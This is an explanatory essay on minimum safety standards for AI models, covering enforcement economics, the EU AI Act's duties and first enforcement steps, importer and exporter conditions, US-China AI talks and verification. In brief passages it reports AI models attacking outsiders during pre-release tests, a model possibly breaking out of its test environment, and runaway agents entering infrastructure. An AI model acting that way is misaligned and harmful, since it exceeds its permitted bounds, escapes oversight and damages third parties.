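A minimum standard works by removing the reward for careless work. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each company expected 50 if both tested their products and 20 if both skipped the tests, while a company that skipped them alone expected 70 and its rival −30. Now suppose a regulator fines any company that sells an untested product:

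| Size of the fine | Best reply to a rival that tests | Best reply to a rival that skips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Skip | Skip | Both skip |
| Between 20 and 50 | Test | Skip | Both test or both skip, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 50 | Test | Test | Both test |

If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fines have to be twice as large. A ban on untested products can replace the fine, because a company that skips the tests then earns nothing. Either way, companies can still compete on price or by being safer than the rule requires.

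Whoever sets the standard therefore needs a test that catches most offenders and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. They also need either a market too valuable for sellers to give up or an agreement between the sellers' governments.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union comes closest to having all of this. Its AI Act applies to developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the duties, which are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely:

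| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents, and information for companies that build on the model | Yes | Some exemptions, under certain conditions | Yes |
| A copyright policy and a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave | No | No | Yes |
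| Reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

So a developer can't escape the safety duties by giving away the weights of a dangerous model. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest Chinese model in October 2026 took about twice that to train, so the EU would probably require its developer to run the same tests as OpenAI or Anthropic if it supplied the model there.

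These duties concern how a developer behaves more than how well its product works. A developer must look for risks and reduce them, but the list sets no limit on the number of wrong doses. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). After the summer's attacks by AI agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

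So far the Commission has mostly requested information. In late August its AI Office sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It is unclear whether the Chinese companies had to answer questions about safety or only about training data.

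The legal force of the requests is unclear too. dpa calls them binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives their title as "Simple request for information". For some AI systems under the Act, a company may ignore a simple request and can be fined only for giving a false or misleading answer. If a model developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

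By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It may lack authority over the incidents that alarmed it, because the Act generally exempts testing before release, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked outsiders during tests. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market, but experts cited in the same article disagree.

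Virkkunen told dpa that global competition was fierce and that companies under pressure might release products they had not tested enough. The fine meant to deter them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, that means €15 million, which could badly hurt a start-up if the Commission could collect it. But a Chinese developer that gives its model away and has no office or customers in Europe has little to lose.

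The Commission could still tell European cloud companies to stop hosting such a model, but attackers who had downloaded it could keep using it. An importer's standard can therefore protect the importer's own buyers more than it protects the public.

### Smaller importers

Countries with less buying power have acted too, though mostly because they distrust the supplier. Neither Australia's purchasing rule against DeepSeek nor South Korea's suspension of downloads required the company to pass a test of its model's errors or safeguards. South Korea did get a new privacy policy, which suggests that a medium-sized market can win a concession that costs the supplier little, but retraining a model costs much more.

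Britain's telecoms law works through network operators, and a similar approach could work for free models. A country could allow its hospitals to use only models that had passed certain tests. The rule would cover a downloaded Chinese model even if the developer had no local office, because the hospital would be responsible for complying.

Small buyers could also act together. Suppose ten health ministries each offer a contract that would earn a supplier 5, and meeting their safety tests would cost the supplier 20. No ministry can persuade the supplier alone, but if all ten demand the same tests, the supplier earns 50 and spends 20. The supplier might offer some ministries a discount to drop the demand, but the plan still works if at least five refuse, since their contracts bring in 25.

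Each ministry has a reason to leave the work to the others, because a supplier that improves its model for them will probably sell the same model to everyone. The EU avoids this problem by binding all its members to one law. Members of Pax Silica or WAICO could also agree on common tests, but each body is led by one of the two exporters, which might not welcome tests that its own companies could fail.

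### Conditions in the exporters' own programmes

An exporting government can set conditions on the help it gives. The order behind the American AI Exports Program requires security measures but does not specify a safety test that a model must pass.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. This also matters for safety, because a company that can make a sale without government help will accept a safety condition only if it costs less than the help is worth. Conditions would therefore have the most effect on deals that couldn't go ahead without federal loans or guarantees.

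Chip licences give Washington more power, because a company can't legally make a controlled sale without a licence. Washington could, for example, require data centres that receive American chips to watch for customers who use the chips for cyberattacks.

The White House accord of September 2026 could be the start of an American minimum standard. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These commitments provide a rough test, but the accord is voluntary and there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

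On the Chinese side, WAICO has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, the Associated Press reports. The members' obligations were still unclear in September, so WAICO gave Chinese suppliers no common safety test. China's draft export controls could do more, because MOFCOM could ask for safety results before allowing a company to put a powerful model on a foreign customer's servers. However, its promise of extra help for exports to WAICO members would make those sales easier without making them safer.

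### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI, but the agreement had produced little by mid-September, according to the Associated Press.

The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. At the Washington summit that followed, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)).

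The channel is meant for emergencies such as the attack on Hugging Face. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if runaway agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate. The governments also have to decide who will answer the messages and what counts as an "incident". The investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

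In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This would come closer to a minimum standard, since governments need a common test before they can require companies to pass it, but sharing methods would not oblige developers to do anything.

Bessent said the presidents agreed at their November 19 meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi also called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,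 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The accounts by VOA and Global Times don't mention one, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump's own position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but the same week he told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

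The governments set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, again alongside their trade talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published that week in the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would put a minimum standard on the agenda.

Tying the talks to trade gives them high-level attention, but it also makes safety easier to use as leverage. Mint reports that Bessent's department helped write the November rule on rented computing, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures days before the Shenzhen meeting. Sheehan's warning about trading safety measures for looser chip controls applies here because the same officials are negotiating safety and chip controls.

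### Whether either side could verify compliance

David Sacks argues that an agreement with China would be foolish because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as the Associated Press quotes him. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where he thinks the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Sacks was talking about a slowdown, which is one of the hardest promises to check. Others are easier:

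| Promise | How the other country could check it |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model refuses certain requests | Download the model and test it |
| An online model refuses certain requests | Test it through ordinary accounts, though the developer could treat suspected testers differently |
| Nobody trains a model above an agreed size | Track chips and the use of computing power |
| Developers test models before release | Examine the results, or trust an outside auditor |
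| Developers protect their models from theft | Inspect laboratories, which could reveal the secrets the protection is for |

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without needing permission from Zhipu or Beijing, so a standard for released models could rely partly on tests that each country runs on the other's models. Sacks's objection is much stronger for work inside a laboratory, including the training of models that a company never releases.

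In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect the two countries to verify commitments by tracking computing power. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Tracking could reveal a very large training run, but not whether a developer had used any of the computing power for safety. Washington's trouble with smuggled chips and rented computing suggests that even the amount of computing power would be hard to establish without China's help.

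Verification matters less if a step is worth taking even when the other side cheats. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States can cooperate with China without trusting it, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain a cyber incident before it spreads through shared software and third countries. A warning can help a suspicious government if it contains details the government can check, such as the addresses of the attacking machines.

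But Zhang and Du also see a prisoner's dilemma in disclosure. A company that reports a failure makes everyone else safer, but it embarrasses itself and may show attackers a weakness. The incident channel doesn't solve this, because a government can only pass on what its companies tell it. A domestic law requiring companies to report incidents would help, and the EU already has one for the most dangerous models.

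Helping a rival become safer carries risks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear launches. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union but withheld it from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

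Some AI safety methods create a similar difficulty, because a test of how well a model can hack could also help a developer train it to hack better, and research into how models work has sometimes led to more efficient models. RAND therefore prefers cooperation on incident reporting and risk management. It points out that all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some incident reporting, so American officials could learn from China's experience. On this view, Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods would be safer if it covered when and how thoroughly to test but left out the most sensitive test questions.

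Even these modest steps depend on politics. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the presidents need only acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would give their officials room to work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first terms were also narrow, but they set out what each supplier should require of a buyer, and the AI talks have not reached that point.

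### When "safe" comes to mean "ours"

If the two countries can't agree, each may promote its own standard. Some observers told the Associated Press that WAICO was a response to Pax Silica. In September, Xi urged the BRICS countries to speed up work on a global framework for governing AI. Washington already refers to security standards that it has approved. The two sides also use different names for the technology. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but China's foreign ministry kept calling it AI.

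Brundage and Werner argue that American leadership on safety, with a commitment to share lessons where appropriate, could make American products more attractive abroad. Competition for buyers would then push both countries toward safer models if buyers could compare the models on the same tests. If each country used its own tests, it could certify its own models and reject its rival's, and a buyer such as a health ministry could not tell from the certificates which model was safer.

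Rival standards would be particularly awkward for a country like Singapore, which has ties to both blocs. They might also make suppliers spend money on two sets of paperwork instead of better safeguards. The two blocs could avoid this without adopting identical laws by accepting each other's test results on a few narrow questions, such as how often a model gives wrong drug doses or how easily an attacker can hijack it. Each bloc could keep its own rules on political content.

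Agreement on misuse would be harder. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out that the two governments would first have to agree on what an unsafe system looks like. It suggests they start by keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, whom both have reason to fear. But each government may want strong hacking abilities for itself, and could define misuse so as to exempt its own agencies.

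Buyers can check whether a standard is about safety or nationality by looking at which models fail. If some American models and some Chinese models fail, buyers can learn something about the products from the results. If every model from the sponsor's country passes and every model from its rival fails, buyers should ask for the underlying results before relying on the certificate.
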